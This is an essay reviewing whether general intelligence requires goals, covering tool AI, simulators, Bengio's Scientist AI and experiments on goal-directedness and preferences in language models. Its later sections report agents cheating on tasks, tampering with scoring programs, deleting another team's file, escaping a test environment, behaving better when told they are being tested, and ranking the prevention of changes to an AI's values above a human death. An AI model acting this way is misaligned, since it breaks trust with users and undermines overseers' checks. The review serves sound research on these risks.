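A machine asked to design a bridge has to settle the span before it can calculate the loads, and calculate the loads before it can choose the steel. If the steel is too heavy, the machine has to try something else. Choosing the steel is a subgoal, and the machine pursues it in the strong sense, since it changes its means when circumstances change. It is hard to see how anything could design a bridge without doing something like this. So if general intelligence is possible without goals, "goals" probably can't include subgoals.

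A subgoal lasts only as long as it helps with the task, though, and the task is a goal assigned by whoever wanted the bridge. A machine could have both without having a lasting final goal, such as maximising the number of bridges. A paperclip maximiser needs a lasting final goal, and the arguments from competence mostly don't show that solving hard problems requires one.

### Keeping to a target despite obstacles

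Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that an AI can't become good at long tasks without coming to want things. By "wanting" he means only that the AI's behaviour brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

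Long projects run into unforeseen problems. A system that changed its target at every setback would rarely finish anything, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. When Soares was writing, AI systems did badly at long tasks, and he was not surprised that they also seemed to want very little. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) gives some support to his view of what long tasks require. It found that AI agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. However, this is a preliminary result about skill, and it does not show how long a system keeps its target.

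Soares also makes a second claim, with what he admits is "even less argument", that the target an AI keeps returning to need not be the one its makers trained it for, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control.

Critics of the first claim imagine pairing a language model with a simple program. The model suggests the next step towards whatever outcome the user has typed, and the program carries out the step and reports what happened. This pair would overcome obstacles, so it would want the typed outcome in Soares's sense, but it would pursue a different outcome just as readily if the user typed that instead. Defenders rightly reply that this still counts as wanting. Both sides can therefore accept that a long task requires an assigned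 goal that lasts as long as the task. Whether training also produces a goal that nobody chose and that outlives the task is a separate question. Even if it does, as a reviewer later pointed out beneath the post, an AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough for that to prevail when the two conflict.

### Choosing what to think about

A machine that only answers questions can still choose which parts of a picture to examine closely, how long to calculate, which examples to learn from and which experiment would help most. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that these choices make agents more intelligent than *tool AIs*, which only supply information for people to act on. Much of the progress in machine translation and image captioning came from attention mechanisms, which let a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Statisticians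 had similarly found, long before, that if they check a trial's results as they arrive, they can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a trial of fixed size would need.

Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does whatever a tool would do. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also doesn't show how big the advantage is. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning, the usual way to train agents, a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Most of an agent's knowledge might still come from a predictor that learned from fixed data.

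A system choosing where to look in a picture needs some standard for a good choice, and accuracy on the current question is enough. That gives it a subgoal within the task, which need not concern anything outside the calculation. Choices that affect more than the current question are riskier. A system that selected whatever would make its *future* predictions most accurate could do well by making the world easier to predict, for example by closing every road to make traffic easy to forecast. So Branwen has a strong case that thinking well involves selecting by some criterion, but the criterion doesn't have to be about the state of the world.

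### Systems that accept any goal

A *goal-conditioned* system takes a goal as one of its inputs. Its policy $\pi$ therefore depends on a goal $\psi$ as well as on the history $h$:

$$a=\pi(h,\psi)$$

The policy $\pi$ will fill a room with paperclips or clear them out, depending on which goal you give it. Nothing in $\pi$ ranks one goal above the other. A taxi driver who will go to any address works in much the same way.

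Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such a system must know a great deal. They consider a world with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. The system counts as competent if, for every goal with up to $n$ successive subgoals,

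$$P(\text{it succeeds})\geq(1-\delta)\times P(\text{the best possible system succeeds})$$

For example, if the best possible chance of success is 80% and $\delta$ is 0.1, the system must succeed at least 72% of the time. There is no assumption that the system has consistent preferences.

Their proof offers the system a series of choices. Suppose that a robot's world contains a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and you want to find out whether the robot's behaviour reflects this. The robot's goal is to ring either a red bell or a blue bell and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it rings the red bell and the door opens at most 50 times, or if it rings the blue bell and the door opens more than 50 times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its only useful choice is which bell to ring. A competent robot will ring the red one. The test is then repeated with 49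 in place of 50, then 48, and so on. A perfect robot switches to the blue bell when the number falls from 30 to 29, which reveals that the door opens about 30 times in 100.

With enough such questions, you can reconstruct the probabilities of the robot's whole world from its choices alone. If $p$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat p$ is the reconstructed one, the error is at most

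$$|\hat p-p|\leq\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, this comes to about 0.07 for a system that can handle 101 successive subgoals and about 0.007 for one that can handle 10,001. Systems competent only at goals they can reach with their next action are an exception, because their choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The reconstruction was still accurate on average, and it was more accurate for agents that could manage longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state of the world. It also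 shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

The theorem shows that a system able to pursue goals on request must have knowledge of the world. It doesn't show that a system with this knowledge must have goals, since an oracle could contain the same world model without acting on it. The theorem also doesn't cover what a system does when nobody has given it a goal, because $\pi$ is undefined without $\psi$. It can't rule out a hidden final goal either, because a paperclip maximiser that saw some advantage in cooperating could pass this test, as it could Hendrycks's. The result therefore makes it easy to describe a generally intelligent system with only assigned goals, but it doesn't show that developers would get one.

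### Tools and services

Several people have proposed general intelligences that would have no goals of their own. The best known is the tool AI of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows its user the result and the reasons for it. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best one. Its calculation doesn't depend on whether the driver takes the route, so nothing in it favours tricking the driver.

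A tool could acquire a goal through how it presents its suggestions. If developers trained it on how often people accepted them, it would be rewarded partly for getting users to accept, and a misleading summary might score better than an honest one. *Tools want to become agents* describes another route. Someone who asks for the best plan wants it to make good use of their resources, and one of their best resources is the AI itself. So the tool may recommend that its owner let it act, which would turn it into an agent if the owner accepted. It doesn't have to want anything to recommend this, since the recommendation could be honest.

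The engineer Eric Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services*, in which many specialised systems together provide general intelligence. To plan a hospital, one service might draw the building, another check the regulations and a third estimate the cost. Each would stop when it finished its job. The full set of services could do anything a single AGI could do, including developing new services.

However, whatever divides up the work could have a goal. A coordinating service would have to keep the work directed at the hospital, monitor progress and replace services that failed, which is the behaviour Soares describes. With a budget and a deadline, it would have an assigned goal. If a health ministry told it to keep waiting lists short and left it running for years, the collection of services would pursue a lasting goal even if the architect and the cost estimator did not. Drexler doesn't dismiss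 such worries. In a passage that *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Simulators

A third proposal concerns language models. In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a *simulator*. It can continue a general's speech or a pacifist's diary equally well, and it need not share the goals of either, just as the laws of physics apply equally to both players in a chess match.

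This distinction is less reassuring if people or programs act on the simulated character's words. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a prompt can evoke a type of person whose goals it never mentions, and that the model may then write what someone pursuing those goals would say. A simulated character who wants to avoid being switched off can cause the same trouble as an agent that has this goal itself. Predicting a planner may also require planning. To predict a chess champion's move in an unfamiliar position, a network has to find strong moves, so it must do much of what the champion does.

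Most people use language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, rather than plain simulators. Bengio and colleagues think this training typically makes the models goal-directed, but experiments are needed to determine how far it does so in current models.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, leads the most developed attempt to build a general intelligence without goals. The 2025 paper calls it *Scientist AI* and divides it into two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that explain the data, and gives each a weight that depends on how well it fits and how short it is. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If $X$ is the situation, $Y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory, it estimates

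$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

Suppose two theories are equally good, and a drug has an 80% chance of causing harm according to one and a 10% chance according to the other. The inference machine should average the two estimates and answer 45%.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another when nothing in the evidence requires it to. A program that learns to classify pictures by fitting the data has no such preference, but it would acquire one if someone artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, treats "someone wrote that X" as a different statement from "X". It can therefore learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote it, whereas a simulator would imitate them.

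The paper considers several ways a machine could acquire goals. One is through self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail this week. If the machine answers 2%, depositors stay calm and the answer is about right. If it answers 95%, they rush to withdraw their money, and that answer is about right too. Since both answers would be accurate, a hidden preference could determine which one the machine gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which removes the choice. They also want the machine to keep no memory between questions, and to learn from a fixed set of data without being rewarded for the effects of its answers.

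Another worry is that the world model might adopt a theory that contains a hidden goal. One reply is that the goal would make the theory longer, and each extra bit would halve the theory's prior weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. This is a good argument about theories, but it is weaker when applied to the machine, because a neural network only approximates the ideal calculation, and the approximation could introduce a goal.

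Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They now describe a single Predictor, which can answer directly or first call on an Explainer to propose relevant statements. Ordinary code around the Predictor takes any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that the Predictor itself rates as too dangerous. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which training never rewards.

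To see why coordination matters, suppose a disaster required 20 underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of occurring by accident. If they were independent, the probability of all 20 occurring together would be $10^{-20}$. But a single flaw in the network might cause all 20, and then the probability would be much higher. The guarantee therefore depends on the paper's argument that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training could produce.

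Scientist AI is still being developed. The 2026 paper states what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, adds that the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. LawZero is also working on such agents. In late July 2026, LawZero announced that it will train and evaluate core components at scale using computing resources donated by the chip company NVIDIA.

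### Designing a vaccine

The 2025 paper describes a cycle of research in which Scientist AI explains data, helps choose experiments and learns from the results. Applied to a vaccine against a new virus, the cycle might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Who or what supplies the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Health officials ask for a vaccine | The officials |
| Explain the data | The world model proposes theories of how the virus infects cells | The training objective, which favours short theories that fit |
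| Choose an experiment | A separate generator proposes experiments that would distinguish the theories | The designers, who decided to score experiments by information |
| Run the experiment | Laboratory staff carry it out and record the result | The staff and whoever approves their work |
| Compare vaccines | The inference machine estimates each candidate's benefits and side effects | The scientists, who choose the questions and weigh the risks |
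| Approve a vaccine | Regulators accept or reject it | The regulators |

The experiment generator comes closest to having a goal. Suppose that two theories are equally likely, and that an experiment will point to the correct one 90% of the time. On average, the experiment removes about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty, so the generator should propose it more often than one that removes 0.1 bits. Deliberately infecting people might be even more informative, so Bengio and colleagues want another copy of Scientist AI to screen the proposals for harm. They would also exclude any "experiment" that works by tampering with the source of the information.

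Now suppose the officials are in a hurry, so they ask what a successful vaccine team would do next, connect the answers to an automated laboratory, and feed each result into the next question. Bengio and colleagues warn that a loop like this turns Scientist AI into an agent. If one vaccine failed, the combined system would try another, so it would have a goal in the strong sense. But as with the oracle and the short program that queried it, the goal would be in the officials' question and a few lines of code, not in the inference machine. It would last until somebody stopped the loop.

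### What people will choose to build

Even if general intelligence doesn't require goals, people may prefer machines that have them. Branwen argues that customers want results, and would rather be at their destination than have good advice about the route. Keeping a person in charge also slows a system down. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, human judgement at first added a great deal. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

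*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also claims that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. If so, companies trying to build tools could end up with agents.

Shah, who denies that intelligence entails goals, takes the commercial argument seriously but draws a different conclusion from it. People want machines that help them achieve their goals, so the person and the machine *together* should pursue a goal, which they can do even if the machine alone has none. For example, a person might decide each morning what needs doing and leave the machine to plan only that day's work. If the person switched projects, the machine would switch too, and it would have no reason to prevent the change. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful planner could do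 a lot of damage in a day. He also accepts that if the machine were much more intelligent than the person, it would probably be best to delegate nearly every decision to it, and the machine would then look mostly goal-directed.

He finds other reasons to expect goal-directed machines. Searching for whatever achieves a goal can turn up solutions that no human had considered, as when AlphaGo played a famous move against a Go champion. Reinforcement learning explicitly aims to maximise reward. Shah doubted that it could produce, say, an artificial chief executive, because learning by trial and error would mean running companies from start to finish many times. That obstacle looks smaller now that developers can start from language models already trained on a great deal of text about running companies.

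Shah gives less weight to the fact that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed, since this correlation has a sample size of one, or a few more if octopuses count, and evolution produced every case. He expects people to build goal-directed AI by default, because they can easily express what they want from a machine as a goal. But he treats this as a reason to look for alternatives while there is still a choice.

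## What experiments on current AI models show

By late 2026, AI models could finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had settled some famous open problems in mathematics. If broad competence brings goals with it, these systems should show signs of them. The fact that companies sell many of these systems as agents is weak evidence of goals, because "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. Most of the relevant experiments used smaller or older models than the ones that settled the mathematical problems.

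### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may measure them well but not use that ability fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by first testing each ability on its own. They then simulated how well the model would do on a larger task if it used its abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. The comparison gives a score, where 1 means the model used its abilities fully and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose random choices give towers 15 cm high on average and a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If it reaches only 16 cm, its score is $(16-15)/(17-15)=0.5$.

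One experiment tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, with a typical error of about 10% per measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when it only had to estimate a block's height. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once.

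Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, though even they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved, but not enough to make up the shortfall. Its towers got worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the goal-directedness score probably reflects something stable about them. The score had little to do with how capable they were. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. This is some evidence against the idea that competence and goal-directedness rise together, although eight models from early 2025 are a small sample. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which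 kept inventing the environment's replies.

The score measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained it to keep answers short or finish quickly, and either aim would make it less likely to repeat measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model has competing goals.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

A system has a goal in the strong sense only if it represents the outcome it pursues, and behaviour alone can't establish that. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore tests a model's behaviour and also examines its internal activity. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received mazes as text and had to reach a marked square one step at a time.

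When the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, the model did about as well as before. It changed its route to suit the new layout, as a system with a goal in the strong sense would. If a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. The researchers suspect that training had taught it to associate keys with progress in games. The model may have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or only a habit of moving towards them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

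To look inside the model, the researchers trained small networks called *probes* to reconstruct the maze from its internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it placed the goal within two steps of its true position. Of the model's steps that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58% would have been correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a blurred map. Another probe looked for plans. It predicted the model's next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it got the next five steps all right only 7% of the time. (Guessing would do so about once in a thousand attempts.)

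This is better evidence than Rajcic and Søgaard's failure to find goals in the weights of small networks, because GPT-OSS-20B was steering towards something. But the text of the maze included the goal square, so it is not surprising that the model's internal activity contains some information about the goal's position. It is harder to show that the model uses this information to choose its steps. The researchers altered the internal activity as if the goal had moved, but this changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once. They say they have not yet established the causal link.

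### Preferences that nobody assigned

In both of these experiments, the goal came from the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that no one had assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. How often the model should choose $x$ over $y$ then depends on the gap between the two averages, divided by their combined spread:

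$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution turns $z$ into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. Choosing answers by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to maximising expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would rescue from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. An agent protecting its final goal would give the same answers, but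 Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in large language models "in a meaningful sense". The paper also calculates how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

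Mazeika and colleagues tested whether such results depended on how they asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and the option labels, rephrased the request, and placed it among software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment but varied the writing task. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog, or with no task. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about two and a half times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay,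 for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region. It didn't do so for any region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

These results leave the broad ordering in *Utility Engineering* intact but undermine its exchange rates. They also complicate the finding that larger models are more consistent, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, while Llama 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to hear. Language models can simulate many kinds of writer, so they may be expressing different opinions in a Reddit post and a school essay much as a ghostwriter would.

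Rewording a question affects a model's answers more when the new version stresses something different. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that switching between positive and negative phrasings substantially changes how biased a model appears in fairness tests. People are also sensitive to such changes, so this doesn't show that models have no preferences. But a model's answer to a single phrasing is poor evidence of a lasting preference.

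### Noise or several rankings

Mazeika's method treats any leftover inconsistency as random noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Under any model of that kind, if a system chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then

$$p_{AC}\geq\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

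where $p_{AC}$ is how often it chooses A over C. So if it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the choices departed from a single ranking by more than noise could explain, and significant departures remained when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

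Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent by itself, and draws on different ones at different times. Its choices could then go round in a circle, as a company board's majority votes can even when no member's preferences do. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single one did. The number needed varied a good deal. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Chawla and colleagues didn't pursue other possible causes, such as the model comparing different pairs by different criteria. They also say that the rankings describe behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the model.

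This result conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it seems to. The inequality is a stricter test than checking for cyclic preferences, because a system's preferences can violate it without forming a cycle. The outcomes *Utility Engineering* compared were also easier to rank. Almost any sensible answerer will rank a free kayak above an asteroid strike, but might rank two mediocre jokes in either order.

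A model that knew the population of every city would answer the questions about cities consistently, and a utility function would fit its answers, but nobody would conclude that it wanted cities to be large. Similarly, a model may rank outcomes consistently because it has learned well how people tend to rank them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, which fits this explanation. Larger models' greater consistency may therefore partly reflect better knowledge, and it is weak evidence that they want anything.

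Inconsistent answers also needn't come from a model's own preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what *other people* would pay for things. Someone who would pay 12 dollars for a mug and 7 for a pen should be indifferent between keeping the mug and swapping it for the pen plus 5 dollars. The models' estimates weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully.

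### Consistent and random mistakes

A paperclip maximiser would make the same "mistake" everywhere, because every departure from what people wanted would serve the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of real models look like this. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

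$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

If the right answer is B and a model always answers C, its error is all bias. If it wavers between A, C and D, much of its error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

A model can become more incoherent in this sense while becoming more reliable. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.02, a quarter of its error is random. A larger model with 0.01 of each has a quarter as much total error, but half of that error is random.

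Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. They didn't give every model every task. Errors were more random on questions that needed more reasoning or more actions. These questions were also harder, but difficulty didn't fully explain the randomness. When they compared attempts at the same question, errors were more random in the attempts with longer reasoning, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

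The effect of size depended on the task. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became, if anything, more random, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate each step of an optimiser looking for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks were better both at aiming for the right point and at reaching it reliably, but their aim improved more quickly with size than their reliability did.

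Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This seems reasonable for models like those they tested. Their prediction is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because choosing between two outcomes is a short task, and errors became most random on long tasks. But their measure covers only errors, and a model that almost always finishes the job is pursuing its assigned goal consistently even if its rare failures are random.

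Their tasks also had clear right answers, and they don't think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, systematic errors will dominate as models improve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence at most against the factory version of the paperclip story, in which people give the machine the wrong goal. It also doesn't rule out that a model that behaves erratically now could behave more consistently after further training. Averaging several answers already makes the errors less random, although an agent whose actions can't be undone can seldom do this.

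### Doing something other than the task

A model can also competently pursue something its user didn't intend. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

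Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This did free up space, so the agent arguably pursued the goal in its instructions, as the factory machine does when it makes paperclips out of everything. In other cases, an agent tampers with the program that scores its work, and its goal is then better described as getting a good score than as doing the task. Gray Swan's percentages combine both kinds of behaviour, so they measure how often agents pursued a goal other than the one their users meant, but not which goal they pursued.

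Cheating can also be a means to an assigned goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a controlled test environment to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This resembles instrumental convergence because a narrow task led the agents to seek outside resources, but it doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the test.

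Low rates of cheating in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and used one environment. The sentence may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted rather than as a warning that somebody was watching. Either way, the model's behaviour depended on what it took the situation to be, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

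### From assigned goals to final goals

There is good evidence that current models pursue assigned goals. They find new routes when a maze changes, fetch the keys they need and sometimes break rules to get a result, so they have goals in the strong sense at least while they work. The evidence for lasting preferences is mixed. In almost any setting, models rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. Their finer preferences often depend on what they are writing, and sometimes no single ranking fits them even when the question stays the same.

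A preference, however stable, is also different from a final goal. Most people would rather a stranger's house didn't burn down, but few organise their lives around preventing it. To show that a model had a final goal, an experiment would have to find an outcome that the model pursued across unrelated tasks, even when this made it do those tasks worse. For example, researchers could give models ordinary office work that included an unmentioned chance to bring about an outcome the models had ranked highly, then see how many took it. Mazeika and colleagues came closest, but they asked models what they would choose and gave them no means of bringing it about. Everitt and colleagues, and the researchers who used the mazes, put a goal in every prompt.

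So none of these experiments found a final goal, and most of them could not have found one. Assigned goals, along with habits and preferences picked up in training, are enough to explain what the researchers saw, including the useless key and the deleted file. Because the models are already very competent, this makes it harder to argue that broad competence requires a final goal. It doesn't refute the claim, since a model might have a final goal that the tests missed.

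## What "alignment" means

Under Premise 2, a system is aligned if it pursues the goal its makers meant it to have. This is one of several definitions in use, and some of the others contradict it.

Alignment is a relation between a system and an *alignment target*, which is whatever the system is supposed to be aligned with, so we can't say whether a system is aligned without specifying the target. For example, an office thermostat set to 28 degrees may be aligned with the person who set it but not with a colleague who finds the room too hot.

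People who agree on the target of alignment can still disagree about what has to match it. Some definitions require good outcomes, some require sincere effort, and some require only the right behaviour. Suppose you hire a gardener to keep your roses alive. If she does everything she can but a late frost kills them, her efforts matched your wishes but the outcome didn't. Another gardener might not care about roses and water them on schedule only because you are watching. His behaviour matches your wishes, but it may change when you go away.

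### Good outcomes

Yudkowsky (2015) gives the most demanding definition in *AI alignment*. The alignment problem is how to develop advanced AIs "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He calls "good" a placeholder for complicated ideas that people are still debating, so two people can accept the definition while disagreeing about which outcomes are good. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something added to a finished machine. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because keeping the bridge up is part of building it.

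By Yudkowsky's definition, a system can be aligned without having any goals. An oracle would qualify if running it turned out well. Pursuing the goal its makers intended is not enough, since they might have intended something foolish or cruel. Premise 2 is therefore false under this definition.

The word "alignment" itself suggests a less demanding meaning. Yudkowsky says it should convey the idea of pointing an AI in a direction, as people have to point a rocket, but a rocket can be pointed accurately at the wrong place.

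### Six targets and one request

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, which can all lead to different actions. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant at 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday, "Wake me at six tomorrow so I can go for a run."

| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | His literal words | Wakes him on Wednesday, which is tomorrow |
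| Expressed intentions | What he meant | Wakes him in five and a half hours |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Lets him sleep until eight, as he has after each of his last thirty alarms |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | Wakes him at seven, when the freezing rain will have stopped |
| Interests | What is best for him | Cancels the run, because he has an injured foot and would run on it even if he knew |
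| Values | What is morally right | Wakes him by vibrating his watch, because his wife has just come off a night shift |

Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that AI shouldn't follow instructions extremely literally. Intentions are a better target, but an assistant may need to know a good deal about people's preferences and values to work out what they intend. Sometimes the user has no relevant intention, as when the assistant detects a gas leak at three in the morning while the user is asleep and has given no instruction about gas leaks. Gabriel argues that artificial agents would need to make sound decisions by default in situations like this.

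Developers often rely on revealed preferences, giving people what their clicks suggest they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that such preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A preference is adaptive if, for example, someone has learned to want little because little was available. Satisfying revealed preferences can also hurt other people, as when pursuing users' attention helps spread misinformation.

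Gabriel favours alignment with values. The main reason, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), is that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and an AI that promoted them would then make things worse. The paper accepts that alignment with instructions or intentions could still be a useful step towards alignment with values. It also assumes a form of premise 1, saying that, given how the field understands intelligence, artificial agents will necessarily pursue *some* goal, so the only question left is which one.

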